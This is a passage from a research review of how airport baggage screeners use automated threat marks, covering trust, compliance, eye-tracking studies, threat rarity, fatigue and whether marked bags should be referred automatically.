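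Students complied with 79 per cent of marks when the false alarms were plausible and 70 per cent when they were not. The paper's abstract states the opposite, but the reported figures and the discussion both support higher compliance when the false alarms were plausible. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 with plausible false alarms and 2.57 with implausible ones.

The extra errors were nearly all false alarms by the students. Their average d′ and response criterion imply a hit rate of about 90 per cent with plausible marks and 87 per cent with implausible ones. Their false-alarm rate was about 19 per cent with plausible marks and 7 per cent with implausible ones. At a checkpoint, false but plausible marks would therefore mainly cause more unnecessary searches. With implausible marks, a screener who has dismissed many on socks and plastic boxes might look less carefully at the next one. The slightly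 lower hit rate with implausible marks is weak evidence for this.

Better software could make this problem more common. As developers eliminate the obvious mistakes, the remaining false alarms will tend to be on objects that look like weapons, which screeners will find harder to dismiss. Explosives are different because an EDSCB responds to material. It can flag a block of marzipan that a screener who recognises the packaging would easily dismiss.

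Half of the students were also told why the software might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. This explanation did not improve their detection, and they took longer to respond to images with a threat (1.6 seconds instead of 1.4). Chavaillaz and colleagues think longer training with examples and feedback might work better. Screeners already receive much more training than these students did, but that training does not necessarily teach them how the software fails.

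### Do screeners trust the software too much or too little?

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines disuse as rejecting correct advice and misuse as accepting wrong advice. The paper is about other kinds of work, but both errors occur in baggage screening. The evidence for disuse is stronger. Screeners dismissed about half of the correct marks on bombs, and the participants of Boskemper and colleagues would have done better by deferring more often. The students who searched for guns and knives also underestimated their software's reliability. On average, they guessed about 71 per cent when it was 91 per cent, and about 62 per cent when it was 72 per cent.

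The evidence for misuse comes mostly from unmarked threats and plausible false alarms. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger found that the same screeners dismissed correct marks and overlooked threats that the software missed. They consider these errors compatible because both become more common when difficult images make the software's advice harder to evaluate.

A simpler explanation is that screeners mostly follow their own judgement. If they can't recognise a bomb, they will dismiss a correct mark on it, and they will pass the same bomb if it has no mark. The first error looks like too little trust in the software and the second like too much, but both would come from poor recognition. This can't be the whole explanation, because screeners detected marked bombs more often than unmarked ones. It could still account for many of the errors, and telling screeners to trust the software more or less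 would not improve their recognition.

Average compliance and reliance can also mislead, since both depend on how often the software is right. In the study of plausible false alarms, compliance was 82 per cent with the more reliable software and 67 per cent with the less reliable one. This drop does not by itself show that students had lost confidence in the poorer software. The more reliable software's marks were correct 91 per cent of the time and the other's 72 per cent, so a person who never made a mistake would have shown a larger drop. Such a person would also have passed 72 per cent of the unmarked images with the poorer software. The students passed 77 per cent, so they must have missed some of the unmarked weapons.

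Researchers need to report compliance separately for correct and wrong marks, and reliance separately for safe bags and those with a threat, as Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger did. If results for correct and wrong marks are combined, a screener who rejects every marked bag can look much like one who judges marks well, provided that most of the marks are correct.

### What trust ratings fail to predict

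Asking screeners how much they trust the software is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In the experiment with electronic devices, 59 screeners who had used the EDSCB completed a 12-item trust questionnaire. Their ratings did not reliably correlate with compliance or reliance. The strongest correlation was −0.22, between trust and compliance with correct marks, so more trusting screeners, if anything, complied slightly less. A sample of this size could miss a weak correlation, but a questionnaire so weakly related to behavior would be little help in identifying screeners who ignore marks.

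Other results are similar. In the study of plausible false alarms, students complied less with the poorer software and knew it was less reliable, yet rated their trust in both versions about the same. In the 2003 study of age, older and younger people judged the aid equally reliable but did not benefit from it equally. Zhou compared trust in different kinds of alarm on five scales at three levels of reliability. Only one of the 15 comparisons was significant, about what chance alone would produce.

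The mismatch makes sense because a screener may think highly of an EDSCB and still dismiss a particular mark when the object inside it is clearly marzipan. A general rating can't capture that decision. It also doesn't distinguish between trusting the software when it marks something and trusting it when it doesn't, and a screener can reasonably do one without the other.

### What gaze could add

Eye tracking could test whether a screener who dismissed a correct mark had examined the marked object. If screeners dismiss marks after a brief glance, and their glances get shorter as false alarms accumulate, that would be strong evidence for a cry-wolf effect. If they study the object for several seconds and still call it harmless, they probably need better training in recognising bombs, or a rule that doesn't leave the decision to them.

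To test reliance when a threat is unmarked, researchers would have to record how screeners search the same images with and without the software. If screeners search less because they rely on the software, they should look at less of an unmarked bag than they do unaided and make more scanning errors. In the chocolate experiment by Müller and colleagues, however, participants who had read a wrong verdict of "okay" often looked at the defect without reporting it. The verdict may have affected how they judged what they saw more than where they looked.

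Gaze alone could not fully explain the second kind of miss, in which a screener looks at an unmarked bomb but clears the bag. The screener may have failed to recognise the bomb, or may have noticed something odd but cleared the bag because nothing was marked. The eye movements could be the same in both cases. Also asking screeners how confident they were after each image might help to distinguish the two. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger collected such ratings in the experiment with electronic devices but left them for a later analysis.

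## Do laboratory findings hold for trained officers at a checkpoint?

Laboratory experiments probably get the direction of most effects right but not their size. Trained screeners seem to gain less than students from marks on guns and knives. Misses should be more common at a checkpoint than in most experiments because threats are rare and some periods are busy. Screeners at work can also ask a colleague or change how the image looks, which should prevent some of the errors they make in a test. A very large gaze recording of US screeners working with marks might show how large some of these differences are, but its results are unpublished.

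### Students gain more from marks

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had 30 certified screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives in 265 greyscale images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had a simulated aid that they could set to frame the suspect object, frame the whole bag or stay off. The aid was 75 per cent reliable. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

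| Measure | Students without aid | Students with aid | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Weapons correctly located | 42% | 57% | 74% | 78% |

The aid clearly helped the students, but the screeners' small gains could be due to chance. Both groups were more willing to call "threat" with the aid. The average d′ and response criterion imply that hit rates rose from about 48 to 67 per cent for students and from about 76 to 84 per cent for screeners, while false-alarm rates rose by about 3 percentage points in both groups.

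This was a weak test of whether marks help screeners. Only 15 screeners had the aid, and three of them never switched it on. Guns and knives were also fairly easy for them to detect, as Chavaillaz and colleagues acknowledge. Bombs are harder to detect, and in the experiment with electronic devices in trays, screeners with an EDSCB detected more bombs than screeners without one. Student experiments therefore probably overstate how much APIDS marks would help professionals detect familiar weapons, but they provide little evidence about the value of marks for explosives.

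Students may also be more vulnerable to misplaced marks because they are less able to recognise a weapon without help. This could explain why Goh's students missed most knives when the mark was elsewhere, while the professionals tested by Huegli and colleagues had an average loss of 8 percentage points. The 2019 experiment included misplaced marks but did not report their results separately, so it can't confirm this. The two groups may also search differently. *Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening* found that screeners tended to work through an image systematically, while students searched more randomly. A mark might disrupt a systematic search less, but nobody seems to have tested that with gaze data.

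The screeners followed the aid more often than the students did, with compliance of 76 per cent compared with 58 per cent, and reliance of 96 per cent compared with 88 per cent. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts judge the aid's reliability better, but skill at finding weapons would produce the same pattern. Because the aid never missed a weapon, a person who ignored it and made no mistakes would have had a reliance of 100 per cent.

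### Rare threats

Half the bags in that experiment contained a weapon. In the miscue experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 24 per cent contained a threat, and in the experiment with electronic devices, 12.5 per cent did. Threats are much rarer at airports, even with threat image projection. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the share of images with a projected threat at about 1 to 4 per cent.

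Buser describes a laboratory study in which 71 professional screeners did an hour-long test twice, once with threats in 50 per cent of the images and once with threats in 12.5 per cent. When threats were rarer, the screeners detected a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and decided faster. Their d′ also rose, but Buser attributes this to the measure's known flaw and concludes that the screeners had only become less willing to report a threat.

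The screeners knew the prevalence in advance, but their criterion still shifted between the first 20 minutes and the next 20. They apparently had to experience how rare threats were before they fully adjusted. A short experiment may therefore understate the effect of rarity even if it uses a realistic prevalence.

Threats are rare at a checkpoint, so screeners should miss more of them there. Both scanning and recognition errors should contribute, since the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found more of both when targets were rare. However, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a four-month field study at an airport, found that screeners still detected about 86 per cent of projected threats, although these appeared in only about 2 per cent of images. Some projected threats have visible flaws that make them easier to spot than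 real ones. Screeners also sent 11 to 12 per cent of all bags for a manual search, partly because passengers often carry forbidden liquids. Rejecting bags so routinely may limit how reluctant screeners become to call "threat".

The effect of rarity on the value of marks is harder to predict. Correct marks could prevent more misses at a checkpoint, because screeners miss more threats there. But a stronger cry-wolf effect could cancel some of that benefit. Comparing marked and unmarked images at a prevalence of 1 or 2 per cent would show which effect is larger. No published experiment with professional screeners seems to have done this.

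### Long sessions and busy periods

Tiredness seems to be less of a problem for laboratory results than one might expect. In Buser's laboratory study, one group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked for an hour without stopping. Sensitivity (d_a) did not fall over the hour in either group, and breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

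In the field study, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. The study covered 2,376 sessions and more than 436,000 images. In the longer sessions, hit rates stayed stable when the workload was low or average but fell over time when screeners inspected many images per minute. At every workload, screeners became slightly faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as the session went on.

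An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, summarised by Buser and colleagues, found a similar pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30. At lower workloads it did not fall. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues tested certified screeners for four hours or 1,000 images. The screeners' hit and false-alarm rates both fell while their sensitivity stayed the same, which again suggests that they became more reluctant to call "threat".

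Workload was high for only about 15 per cent of images in the field study. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload, time of day and date combined. But the screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and could stop when they felt tired, so their sessions averaged 35 minutes rather than 60. Performance could decline more in a noisy lane with fixed shifts.

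None of these studies tested how marks would change their findings. A screener who is speeding up and growing less willing to reject bags might dismiss more marks and search unmarked bags less thoroughly. Buser and colleagues cite research in other fields showing that people depend more on automation when their workload is high, but they did not test this. Rieger's novices did not rely on automation more when they were short of time, though they got a verdict on the whole bag instead of a mark on one object.

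### The Sandia recordings

One project came close to testing marks, gaze and trained screeners together under realistic conditions. FCW's *How Sandia researchers get inside TSA employees' heads* (2014) reported that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had already studied TSA screeners and would use eye tracking next. The main purpose was to find out whether the TSA's 30-minute limit on X-ray sessions was justified.

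In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), screeners sat at a simulator built to look and work like a two-view X-ray machine, with the same monitors and a copy of its control panel. Three cameras recorded their gaze 60 times a second. They inspected bags for two hours without a break. The images came from a set of 1,000, of which 99 contained a bomb or bomb parts.

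The X-ray machine's software drew boxes around suspect items. If a bag had any boxes, the screener first had to clear them as a group and then give a separate verdict on the whole bag. The second verdict may have reminded screeners to look beyond the boxes, which could have reduced the harm from misplaced boxes. Because screeners cleared the boxes as a group, their verdict alone could not show how they had judged each one, though their gaze might show which ones they had inspected.

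The researchers also X-rayed each of the 99 threat bags with the threat removed and drew boxes around the same areas as before. This lets them compare how screeners looked at the same boxed area of nearly the same bag with and without a bomb in it. But they did not show the bags with boxes to one group of screeners and without boxes to another. They planned to adjust statistically for the number of boxes, which can't fully separate the effect of a box from the effect of the suspicious-looking object inside it.

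Speed and colleagues finished collecting data from 187 screeners at six airports, who had an average of seven years' experience. The screeners inspected an average of 467 bags each, which gave 87,438 verdicts and more than 80 million gaze measurements. If threats were spread evenly through the set, each screener saw about 46 threats. By comparison, the gaze analysis by Sterchi and colleagues had usable data from 18 screeners. Speed's team planned to analyse the time to first fixation, scan patterns and types of error, which would have shown how often trained screeners miss bombs without looking at them.

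In a 2019 presentation of the project, Speed and colleagues said they were "not able to share the results" and referred detailed questions to the TSA. No results appear to have been released by December 2026.

Secrecy protects information that an attacker could use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the published findings hold in a much larger sample. It is also unclear what the withheld evidence shows overall. In 2015 Speed and colleagues described the existing TSA studies of performance over time as sensitive and their results as mixed. If agencies are more reluctant to release results that expose a weakness, the public evidence will make screening look better than it is.

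Published studies have smaller gaps for the same reason. *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* omits the hit rate required of operators because that figure is classified, and Huegli and colleagues could not release their individual data. Independent researchers therefore struggle to reanalyse results or repeat experiments with the same images. This matters more because one researcher, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote many of the main published experiments on professional screeners and marks.

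### What screeners do at work besides looking

Most laboratory tasks give a person one image and two possible answers. Swann, Popovic and Wiredja (2024) used video and eye tracking to observe 39 screeners during their normal work at an Australian international airport (*Visual inspection problem-solving strategies at different experience levels*). Besides scanning the image and giving a verdict, the screeners changed the image's appearance and asked colleagues whether an object was a threat. Swann and colleagues call these additional activities problem solving.

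Less experienced screeners did more problem solving, but less effectively. They tended to keep examining the image without using other tools, or to leave the decision to someone else. More experienced screeners often needed no problem solving, and when they did need it, they worked more efficiently and independently. According to QUT, beginners needed about six months on the job to solve problems about as well as experienced screeners, longer than they needed to learn to scan an image. An earlier study, *Airport Security Screener Problem-Solving Knowledge and Implications* (2019), likewise argues that screeners' knowledge affects how well they solve problems.

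Image tools and help from colleagues should reduce recognition errors more than scanning errors. A screener who sees a strange orange block can switch to a view that shows only organic materials, or ask a colleague. Neither helps with a knife that the screener never noticed. Experiments that exclude tools and colleagues may therefore overstate how often screeners dismiss a correct mark, because the mark directs them to an object they can ask about. These experiments are less likely to overstate how often screeners miss a threat elsewhere in the bag.

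Asking for help could also spread an error. If a colleague sees only the marked object and agrees that it is marzipan, both may consider the bag resolved. The Australian research did not set out to test this. Field recordings are poorly suited to studying misses, since real bombs almost never appear. If researchers recorded gaze while the airport projected threats onto the images, they could study officers in normal working conditions and know the right answer, at least for the projected threats.

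### Tying gaze to a bag that turns

CT lets screeners rotate the bag and zoom in, which changes the task. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues compared this with fixed top and side views in two online experiments, reported in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*. They analysed data from 695 members of the public, who searched computer-generated bags for 20 or 30 minutes without automated marks. One bag in five contained a target, which was a gun, knife or bomb. In the second experiment, people with fixed views also had to reject bags containing liquids or laptops, as screeners using older machines do.

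People who could rotate the bags were more accurate on bags with and without a target. In the first experiment, where everyone had the same targets, their odds of detecting a target were about twice those of people with fixed views. People who could rotate the bags generally took longer, particularly when there was no target. With both displays, people became faster and missed more targets over time, so rotation did not prevent the drift towards answering "no threat".

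Professional screeners may not get the same benefit from CT alone. Godwin and colleagues cite studies by Hättenschwiler and colleagues in which trained screeners detected bombs better with CT than with ordinary X-ray images only if the CT display also had automated marks. Results from two-view machines might therefore understate how much screeners depend on marks when they use CT. But CT also lets screeners rotate the image of the bag, which makes it easier to check whether a mark is right and to find a knife hidden in the first view.

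Godwin and colleagues did not record gaze. To keep the region of interest on a knife while the bag turns, researchers would have to record the viewing angle and zoom whenever the display changes, calculate the knife's position on the screen at each moment, and compare it with the gaze recorded at that moment. If rotating the bag moves the knife across the screen at 10° of visual angle per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second puts the region 1° away from where the screener saw the knife, which is twice the error of the tracker that Sterchi and colleagues used.

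The usual definition of a fixation is also a problem, because a person following a rotating knife keeps looking at it while their eyes move. Software that groups gaze by position on the screen might split this into several fixations or discard it. Because the image is partly transparent, a knife, a laptop behind it and the lining of the bag can all appear at the same point on the screen, and the tracker can't show which of them the screener was examining.

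Medical researchers have begun to solve a simpler version of the problem. Radiologists usually read CT scans as a stack of flat slices, so the slice on display gives the depth of each fixation. In *Visual Search Patterns in 3D Pancreatic Imaging*, Anikina, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2026) matched the gaze of two radiologists to their movement through the slices of abdominal scans. In *CT-ScanGaze*, Wu, Nguyen and Le (2025) released what they describe as the first public gaze dataset for medical CT. It has only 57 distinct pairs of gaze recordings and reports, according to *XGLASS* (2026), which calls such data scarce.

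No gaze study of CT baggage screening seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. CASRA's unpublished recordings could be the first if they used CT images. The medical methods would help synchronise gaze with the display, but a rotatable, transparent image of a bag has no single slice that shows how deep a fixation falls. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by analysing only the moments when the image is still, but they would miss what screeners see while turning it.

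## How should screener and software share the work?

For explosives, the evidence favours sending every bag the software marks to secondary screening, while the screener still searches the whole image for anything the software missed. Letting screeners dismiss marks on guns and knives is easier to defend, because they recognise those weapons better than explosives. These conclusions rest on experiments that recorded participants' decisions but not where they looked. Eye-tracking studies have tested two other ways of helping people search, but they used letters and aerial images instead of bags.

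### When is the screener a second check?

Suppose that the software misses 25 per cent of threats, and that the screener misses 20 per cent of the threats the software has missed. A threat gets through only if both miss it:

0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

Now suppose that the lack of a mark makes the screener less careful, so that the screener misses 30 per cent of those threats:

0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075

The software is as good as before, but 7.5 per cent of threats now get through instead of 5 per cent.

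It is tempting to do the first calculation with the screener's miss rate for all threats. That works only if the two sets of errors are independent, meaning that the screener misses the same share of threats whether or not the software has missed them. Relying on a missing mark breaks this independence, but so do threats that are hard for both. Suppose that half of all threats are easy and half are hard. The software misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. The screener ignores the software completely and misses 5 and 35 per cent. Their average miss rates are still 25 and 20 per cent, but more threats get through:

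0.5 × (0.10 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.40 × 0.35) = 0.0725

That is almost as many as in the example with over-reliance.

The software and the screener can also be weak on different threats. If the software misses 5 per cent of one half of the threats and 45 per cent of the other, while the screener misses 35 per cent of the first half and 5 per cent of the second, only 2 per cent get past both. This may be possible in explosives detection. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), trained screeners can recognise a complete bomb by its wires, detonator and power source. Bare explosives have none of these parts and often look like harmless organic material, so screeners need more help with them.

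A screener who searches only the marked areas cannot find the 25 per cent of threats that the software leaves unmarked, so they don't provide a second check. They can only remove marks. If they confirm 90 per cent of the correct marks, screener and software together detect 67.5 per cent of threats, compared with 75 per cent for the software alone.

This screener can still filter out false alarms, and some airports use people this way on purpose. In hold baggage screening, software first flags suspicious areas and screeners then inspect the flagged bags (CASRA, 2026). ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) notes that the software can clear some hold bags without a screener seeing the image. Screeners who are better at filtering wrongly clear fewer bombs. In an experiment with 51 professionals, CASRA found that 3D images improved the joint performance of screeners and software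 compared with 2D images of the same quality. But screeners who inspect only flagged bags cannot catch a bomb in a bag that the software never flagged.

CASRA's *News & Newsletter* suggests that cabin baggage could move the same way, with EDSCB and APIDS together one day screening a share of bags with no human inspection. Zhou simulated something similar by hiding every image that the software judged safe. As a result, students never saw 3 of every 30 threats with the 90 per cent reliable software, and 9 of every 30 with the 70 per cent reliable version. Students with the less reliable software said this was unacceptable, while those with the more reliable software were willing to delegate.

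### Should screeners be able to dismiss a mark?

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared on-screen alarm resolution, automatic referral and screening without software in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Automatic referral gave the best detection by screeners and software together, but it slightly raised their joint false-alarm rate, to a level the researchers considered acceptable for airports.

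The benefit of the software depended on the screener's experience. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without it, so it improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved on both. In *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, a thesis that includes this work, Sterchi (2019) reports that detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule the software. A mark that screeners can dismiss may therefore do little to help them detect the threats they find hardest to recognise.

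The 2020 experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger supports the same conclusion. It tested three simulated EDSCB with on-screen alarm resolution. The first resembled two-view machines then in use. The second had about the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.9) but a more conservative criterion. The third simulated an airport that switches on the first system for only a quarter of bags. CASRA reports the results.

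| Simulated EDSCB | Software hit rate | Software false-alarm rate | Marks that were correct | Marks that screeners complied with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, but for screeners using the standard system this is because two kinds of mistake offset each other. They dismissed about half of the correct marks on bare explosives and accepted some wrong marks. Compliance would also match the share of correct marks if a screener never made a mistake, so a close match does not by itself show good judgement.

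The value of a screener's check depends on the type of threat. Screeners and software together detected between 79 and 88 per cent of complete bombs, even when the software alone detected only 21 per cent. For bare explosives, however, screeners using the standard system did worse than the system would have done alone.

Letting screeners dismiss the software's marks kept needless searches down. The standard system wrongly marked four times as many harmless bags as the other two, but the screeners' final false-alarm rates were similar with all three systems.

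CASRA recommends telling screeners to refer every marked bag if fewer than half of the marks are correct, which in practice is the case at every airport. Only about 1 to 2 per cent of images at a checkpoint contain real or simulated explosives, even counting projected threats and covert tests. At that prevalence, between 4 and 8 per cent of the standard system's marks would be correct, compared with 11 to 20 per cent for the system with fewer false alarms. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, software with an 80 per cent hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 per cent for half of its marks to be correct.

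### How much detection does referral buy, and at what cost?

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose the software marks 75 per cent of threats and 7 per cent of harmless bags. The screener confirms 90 per cent of correct marks and 10 per cent of false ones. Among unmarked bags, the screener finds 80 per cent of threats and refers 3 per cent of harmless bags.

With on-screen alarm resolution, the shares of threats detected and of harmless bags referred are:

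0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.875

0.07 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.03 ≈ 0.035

With automatic referral, they are:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95

0.07 + 0.93 × 0.03 ≈ 0.098

Misses fall from 12.5 to 5 per cent, but needless referrals nearly triple. The invented screener judges marks far better than the professionals did in Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment with bombs inside electronic devices. The table applies the same calculation to the results of that experiment, assuming that screeners would treat unmarked images the same way under either rule.

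| Measure | Invented case | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats detected, on-screen resolution | 87.5% | 53% | 39% |
| Threats detected, automatic referral | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images referred, on-screen resolution | 3.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless images referred, automatic referral | 9.8% | 18% | 13% |

For the experiment, "threats" in the table means bombs only. A bomb also counts as detected in the figures once its bag has been referred, although the next officer still has to find it.

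Automatic referral improves detection much more with real screeners than in the invented case, because the real screeners dismissed so many correct marks. Much of that gain would disappear if training taught them to recognise the bombs. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) recommends teaching screeners who resolve alarms on screen that some explosives are hard to tell from harmless organic material, and referring bags when they can't resolve a mark. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) evaluated a protocol for resolving alarms on screen and concluded that it could further improve detection with 3D images. Better judgement could not raise detection above the level reached with automatic referral, because screeners who may dismiss marks can at best confirm every correct one.

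The argument for on-screen resolution is therefore that it reduces the number of bag searches. In the invented case, automatic referral would require about 840 extra searches for each additional threat found if one bag in 1,000 contained a threat, and about 840,000 if one in a million did.

Those searches also take time and staff. If a lane handles 300 harmless bags an hour and each secondary search takes two minutes, one officer would spend about 21 minutes of each hour searching with on-screen resolution and about 59 minutes with automatic referral. An officer that busy would have almost no time to catch up after several marked bags arrive together. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying search times, the average wait would rise from about one minute to more than an hour and a half if the lane stayed that busy for long enough. A second officer would cut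 it to about 40 seconds, so automatic referral may require one more officer but not permanently slow the lane.

Real checkpoints are more complicated, so Sterchi and Schwaninger simulated them in 2015. They varied the software's false-alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time needed to resolve an alarm with explosives trace detection. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018) reports that they simulated 192 conditions for 200 hours each, which would have taken about six years at a live checkpoint. According to Sterchi, throughput fell as software false alarms increased, but fast alarm resolution and screeners with few false alarms of their own helped offset this.

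Based on these simulations, CASRA considers it feasible to send 5 per cent of bags to secondary screening without extra staff, but calls 20 per cent impractical. Whether automatic referral is practical therefore depends heavily on the machine's false-alarm rate. By 2021 some two-view systems had rates below 10 per cent, and airports and manufacturers expected CT systems to get below 5 per cent. If they have, the main objection to automatic referral is now much weaker.

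Another objection to automatic referral is that threats are also rare for the officer who searches the referred bags. Someone who searches hundreds of harmless bags for every bomb may start to search less carefully too. This should affect trace detection less than a hand search, because a machine analyses the sample, but the officer still has to collect it properly.

These arguments apply less strongly to guns and knives. Screeners can often see whether a marked object is a knife, whereas an X-ray image may not contain enough information to distinguish an explosive from marzipan. It therefore makes sense that the EU currently distinguishes between EDSCB alarms, which are referred automatically, and APIDS alarms, which are resolved on screen. This would make less sense if most APIDS false alarms were on objects that closely resembled weapons.

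### Can the screener search without the marks?

When a marked bag is automatically referred for a second check, the screener has less reason to search the rest of it. A knife next to the marked marzipan could get through if the next officer only tests for explosives. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend that screeners continue to inspect the whole image for guns, knives and bombs, even when the bag is going to secondary screening.

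Telling screeners to search the rest of a marked bag may not be enough. The screeners in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues knew that a marked bag might contain another threat, but miscues still made them miss knives. The professional screeners in Sterchi's study rejected more bags when told to be cautious, but there was no sign that they looked in more places. ICAO's sample training module covers the risk of relying too much on the software's frames, but ICAO gives no evidence that such training changes how people search.

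A stricter method is to show the mark only after the screener has searched the image and recorded a verdict. During that search, the mark can't attract the screener's eyes or make the rest of the bag seem safe, so coverage and scanning errors should match those of an unaided search. The mark then prompts a second look at one place. If that look took two extra seconds and the software marked 7 per cent of bags, it would add an average of only about 0.14 seconds per bag.

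Delaying the marks until after the screener's first search may achieve little by itself, however. Boskemper and colleagues varied the timing of an aid's advice and found that participants used it with similar inefficiency each time. Their aid gave text advice on the whole image, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for marks on one object. Screeners might also rush the first search because they know help is coming, and they could still dismiss a correct mark on the second look. Delayed marks could therefore reduce scanning errors without improving recognition, unless the airport also referred every marked bag.

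With automatic referral, the screener may not need to see explosives marks. The machine could send the bag to secondary screening and show the mark to the officer there, who needs to know where to look. The first screener would search a plain image, so a frame could not distract them from a knife, and its absence could not suggest that the bag is safe. This should keep the two checks more independent than any warning could, although screeners might still relax because they know the software is running. Researchers could easily test this by comparing gaze and hit rates for the same bags with visible and hidden marks, but no published experiment with screeners seems to have done so.

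### Should the software show how sure it is?

A yes-or-no mark doesn't show the software's level of confidence, so in theory a graded alarm gives the screener more information. The table shows how informative the four messages in Zhou's experiment were when the software was 90 per cent reliable. The last column is a calculation of how often each message would accompany a threat if only 1 per cent of bags contained one, instead of the 30 per cent in the experiment.

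| Message | Share of threats | Share of harmless bags | Chance of a threat in the experiment | Chance of a threat at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | 80% | 4% | 89% | 16% |
| Warning | 10% | 6% | 43% | 1.7% |
| Possible safe | 7% | 10% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Safe | 3% | 80% | 2% | 0.04% |

The messages contained useful extra information, but students did worse with them than with plain "Danger" and "Safe" when the software was 90 per cent reliable. With 70 or 80 per cent reliable software, the difference was too small to be convincing. Zhou nevertheless recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems, partly because students in the 70 per cent group said they wanted more information. Their preference doesn't show that graded alarms improve detection.

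If graded alarms worked as intended, a "Warning" should make screeners look longer at the marked object, and "Possible safe" should make them search more of the bag. Zhou did not record gaze, so it is unknown whether either happened. Students tended to clear harmless bags faster with graded alarms, although wider searches would probably have taken longer. The difference in speed could have been due to chance.

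Grades might be more useful for deciding who handles a mark than for advising the screener. On the figures in the table, automatically referring only the "Danger" bags would send 80 per cent of threats and about 4 per cent of harmless bags to secondary screening. Screeners could resolve the "Warning" bags on screen. Referring both groups would raise those figures to 90 and 10 per cent. A busy airport might have the capacity for only the first option, and would then have to accept that screeners will dismiss some correct warnings.

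### What if every item had a frame?

A frame around one object makes the others less prominent. Framing every object avoids this, and Li and colleagues found that it can reduce misses. In their first experiment, 20 students searched for a T among Ls in visual noise. Each display appeared twice, once with yellow squares around all 24 letters and once without.

The squares reduced misses only for the faintest targets. With the squares, the students' fixations were shorter and landed closer to the letters. Most of the remaining misses of faint targets seemed to be recognition errors. The squares therefore seem to have guided the students to places they would have skipped, without making them better at recognising what was there. The squares did not reliably change response times in this experiment, but they slowed the search for high-contrast targets in a second one.

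The researchers showed each display twice to find out whether people miss the same targets again. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the product of the two miss rates, but if they are fixed, a person who misses a target once will always miss it. The same question of independence arises when a screener works with software. In earlier work by Li and colleagues, misses of clearly visible letters were essentially random, misses in harder displays were a mix of random and fixed, and highlighting mainly reduced the fixed ones. A second look by the same screener may therefore catch a knife missed by chance, but it will help less with a bomb the screener never recognises.

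Highlighting might help screeners to notice faint objects, such as a thin sheet of explosive. But the objects in a bag overlap, unlike the letters in the letter search, so the software would have to decide where each one begins and ends. Dozens of frames could also cover details that a screener needs to see, and any object without a frame might become even easier to overlook. Two prompts to look around failed to improve the letter search: a dot flashed at random positions and a window that moved across the display in a spiral.

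### Can software tell when a search is finished?

An eye tracker could also help by estimating whether the screener has searched enough. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) presents such an aid for a task in which people searched simulated aerial images for a person and judged whether that person had a weapon.

The researchers first measured how well people detected the targets at different distances from where they were looking and with different viewing times. They then estimated how accuracy rose with search time and the number of eye movements, and how it depended on where the person had looked. The aid recommended moving on once it calculated that further searching would add little, and it could recommend looking further if someone tried to finish too early. People using the aid were about 1.5 times as efficient, with no loss of accuracy.

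The aid recommended when to stop searching rather than where to look, so it should be less likely than a mark to draw the eyes towards a harmless object. In baggage screening, it could keep a screener who has dismissed the marzipan from clearing the bag without looking at the side pocket. But a recommendation to stop could also give screeners a new reason to trust an incomplete search, much as the absence of a mark can.

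The aid would be hard to adapt to baggage because it requires an estimate of how visible each kind of threat is. Deza and colleagues based their stopping point on the weapon, which took longer to detect than the person holding it. An aid for screeners would likewise have to be set for the threats that are hardest to detect, and screeners may miss some well-hidden bombs however long they look. Tracker error could also cause the aid to record a small object as searched when the screener had looked at the object next to it.

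### What can a gaze record prove about human oversight?

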